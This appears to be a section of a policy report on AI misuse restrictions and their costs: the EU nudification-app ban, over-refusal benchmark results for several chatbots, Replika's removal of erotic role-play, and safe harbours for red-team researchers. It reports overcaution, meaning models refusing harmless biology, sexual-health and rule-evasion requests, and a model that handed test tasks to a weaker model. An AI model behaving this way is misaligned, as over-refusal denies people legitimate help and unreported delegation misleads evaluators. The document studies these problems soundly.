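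People can break the ban by selling a system or by using one, but use breaks it only if they intend to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home is mainly a matter for criminal law.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission also has powers over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. This could matter for Grok, which Vergnolle concludes is either part of X's service or closely related to it.

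Fines are little threat to an anonymous website operator in Belize, so the Commission is also looking at how people find these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. If those companies remove the apps and links, fewer people will come across substitutes, though substitutes will still exist. The piracy research suggests this could help with casual users.

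The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet know its effect, and the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. One starting point for measuring it is a recent audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, in which Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight had manipulated images still online. In an overlapping count, they found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

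Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover those gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also found 26 members whose names still appeared in search results for websites that had been taken down. A repeat of the audit would therefore need to count live images separately. Otherwise, old search results could hide a real fall in abuse, or their removal could be mistaken for a fall.

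## What do restrictions cost, and who bears the cost?

The EU's ban on nudification tools does little harm to legitimate users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to create a fake nude from a stranger's photo. Most restrictions are less precise. A filter for abusive text can block a victim who quotes her abuser, and an age check meant to keep children out also applies to adults. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. The burden falls mostly on people who did not intend to harm anyone.

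### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 5,914 harmless prompts from several such tests to six models in August 2026, along with some harmful ones. The table shows how often three of the models refused:

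| Test | Requests | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 32.8% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 45.2% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 97.8% | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 98.4% | 91.6% | 82.2% |

Current models now rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests, such as XSTest, but still often refuse those in newer tests, which look more suspicious. Some of this over-refusal seems avoidable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about as many of the harmful StrongREJECT requests as Haiku did, but far fewer harmless requests. The HarmBench results suggest that the rest is harder to avoid, since the model that refused the fewest harmless requests also let through more harmful requests than any other.

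These figures include only refusals that the model wrote. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent of prompts, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent. A developer could therefore report a low refusal rate for a model even though its users got no answer to almost a quarter of prompts like these.

Developers' own tests give much lower refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests using harmless questions on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none through the API and 0.34 per cent on claude.ai, where it has extra safety instructions. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless uses.

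In the same tests, the extra instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent. That is about 49 fewer bad answers per 1,000 harmful requests, with three or four extra refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. The extra refusals would outnumber the bad answers prevented only if harmless sensitive requests were more than about 14 times as common as harmful ones. They may well be, but a wrongly refused user can often rephrase the question, while the target of a harmful answer may have no remedy.

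Over-refusal is also severe in some subjects, which averages hide. *RefusalBench* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 a dozen harmless questions about biological research five times each, and the model refused 91.7 per cent of the time. The set of questions was small, and developers fear weapons more than harassment in this subject, but the result shows that a low overall refusal rate can be of little use to someone who works in a field where the model often refuses.

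### When the subject is abuse or sex

Some models have refused people when a refusal is most hurtful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72 per cent of them used identical words. When a message was emotionally charged, the model sometimes put a line of sympathy before the same stock refusal. Newer models varied their refusals and explained them, which gives users some idea of what to ask instead.

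Language models have given some strange refusals on sexual subjects. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 405B to judge the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sex. The model refused, replying that it could not help with sexual activity between adults and minors, although the statement had nothing to do with minors.

These are test results from older models, so they don't show how often chatbots turn away real victims or patients today. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 are reassuring but limited. On claude.ai, the model refused 0.17 per cent of harmless questions about child safety and 0.45 per cent of those about suicide and self-harm.

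Removing every unnecessary refusal still wouldn't ensure that people get helpful answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), health experts checked answers to about 14,000 questions that more than 9,000 people had asked in Nepali. Only 35.1 per cent of the answers were accurate, adequate and free of major usability or safety problems.

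Refusing to help people get round rules could also harm those whom somebody else controls. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 AI model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, even though in most cases they discussed the reasons against the rule. Such a model could refuse to help a woman open her own bank account if her partner has forbidden it.

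Usage policies can cause similar problems. Klyman points out that bans on sexual content stop sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, a use that might spare them some harassment, and that bans on drug-related content can obstruct services that help drug users stay safer. Anthropic's tests include an example of the second problem. When asked about injecting a drug, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted this as a failure. A drug charity might consider the same answer good advice. If developers train models to do well on such a test, the harm to drug users won't appear in any over-refusal score.

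### Whose words get flagged

Filters wrongly flag some groups more often than others. The classic evidence comes from social media filters. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers labelled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The classifiers learned this bias from the workers who labelled their training examples. Those workers marked African American English as offensive more often than other English, but did so less when the researchers told them which dialect they were reading. Developers can therefore reduce the bias by changing how they collect labels, without giving up the filter.

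Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, showed a different kind of unevenness, refusing more often for some racial groups than for others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had it answer a survey on abortion as if it were various women. It refused for 8.1 per cent of the white women and 75.0 per cent of those whose race was given as "Other". The second group was probably small, because the model refused for only 8 to 10 per cent of the women overall. The women were imaginary, so the result doesn't show that the model treated its own users this way. But the questions were the same for every woman, so her description should not have determined whether the model answered.

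There is better evidence of improvement across languages. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to several models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused only 0.44 per cent of the questions overall, but it refused 2 per cent in Zulu, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and none in English or German. About 14 of its 16 refusals were in Zulu or Swahili. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions in all nine languages combined, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The gap between languages has nearly closed on this test, which did not cover dialects or questions about harassment.

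### What Replika's users lost

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbot, Replika. Earlier that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children. Chatbots that had played the role of a lover for months, often for paying subscribers, now changed the subject when users wrote something sexual. Some users were so distressed that moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

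De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users felt that their companion had lost its identity, and the more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who post on a forum about a companion app are likely to be among its most attached users, so the study is better evidence of how deep the loss could be than of how many people felt it.

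In late March Luka offered the old version back to anyone who had joined before 1 February. Newer users did not get it.

Restricting companions earlier, before people become so attached, might spare new users such grief, but it wouldn't help existing ones. The removal did help users who didn't want sexual advances, as complaints of sexual harassment by Replika fell after it. Luka had caused the conflict between the two groups by building a chatbot that made advances to people who didn't want them. If Replika had reliably stopped when a user said no, Luka could have protected those users without taking anything from the others.

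Notice also matters. Character.AI phased out teenagers' open-ended chats over about a month, but Replika's users had no such chance to prepare.

### Researchers who risk a ban

To find out whether a chatbot will write threats or undress someone in a photo, a tester has to ask it to. This usually breaks the developer's rules, so the developer can close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney also blocked the artist's credit cards and email addresses.

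The threat of a ban affects research even if companies seldom carry it out, because many researchers need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some may choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of images, or share their results only with close contacts. Their account comes from informal discussions with people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who was deterred entirely. Some of the strongest evidence about sexual chatbots came from adults who posed as children, and a company could treat that as a breach of its terms too.

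Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, including under American laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking technical locks on copyrighted work. It does not get to be the only judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers independent review of requests for access, and restores any account it has wrongly closed.

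In return, researchers would respect people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

An abuser might pretend to be a researcher. The proposal deals with this by basing protection on conduct instead of job title, so someone who harassed a real person would have no protection. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. But a company's promise cannot protect anyone from prosecution. Where making sexual images of children is a crime, a researcher who does it to test a filter may be committing that crime, and only governments can create an exemption.

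More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their rules disproportionately against such work, according to Klyman. Companies have only partly responded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, and that Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers disclosed the flaws properly. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI, for example,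 chooses the members of its testing network and commissions their work.

That March OpenAI (2026) began paying the public for reports of some safety problems, mainly with AI agents. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. It also excludes general ways round OpenAI's content policy unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Someone who found that ChatGPT would write harassing messages might therefore have to show that this led to harm to earn a reward.

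Other assessments suggest that outside scrutiny remains weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called external reviews of leading models "far from independent". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that developers' average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in one independent test to a weaker model, so the score reflected the work of both models.

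### Identity checks and private conversations

People often ask a chatbot about sex or abuse because they don't want to ask anyone they know. The Nepali health study gives anonymity and freedom from judgement as reasons for using one. Requiring a passport or a selfie removes some of that anonymity, and people who fear exposure may not ask. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said attackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which people had supplied to dispute decisions about their age.

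Estimating age from behaviour doesn't require documents, but the company has to analyse what people do. Enforcing usage rules also requires monitoring, and Klyman warns that this can lead to privacy breaches if a company protects the data badly. Scatter Lab's chatbot, for example, repeated details from other people's private messages.

Monitoring has also protected people. It let OpenAI warn the FBI about Darren Zhou. A service that kept no records would have protected his privacy but left his former girlfriend less safe. The sensible compromise is to collect less data, delete it sooner, and ask for proof of age only for the features that need it, so that a user wouldn't have to show a passport to ask about contraception.

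### Who decides what a chatbot may write?

Klyman objects that developers write their rules without input from users or outside partners, largely to limit their own legal, political and reputational risks. Individual users can't negotiate these rules. Social media companies have faced repeated accusations of enforcing their rules more harshly against Muslims, people of colour and dissidents, and Klyman expects AI companies to have similar problems.

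Competition reduces this power somewhat. Of the 30 policies in Klyman's study, nine banned political content such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban. A campaigner refused by one company can therefore go to another, and so can a harasser. If all companies adopted the same rules, neither would have that option.

Letting governments decide would not necessarily make speech freer. Under Chinese guidance, developers should prevent the "subversion" of state power, and the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users to damage the state's honour. Companies could instead consult the public. In one experiment, researchers surveyed Americans about how a chatbot should behave and adjusted an Anthropic model to match the answers. Surveys let more people influence the rules, but a majority may still favour restricting something a minority needs.

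Free-expression arguments can also leave out the victims of abuse, who never agreed to any terms of service. When a developer waits for better evidence or a more accurate filter, these victims suffer the abuse that happens in the meantime.

This reply is strong only where a restriction prevents harm. Anderljung and Hazell argue for restricting what an AI system can do when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and the restriction can be targeted. A block on undressing real people meets those conditions well, because it takes almost nothing away from other users. A ban on all sexual text is much harder to justify for adults. It blocks sex education and wanted role-play along with the abuse, and it doesn't help a woman whose harasser uses a different program.
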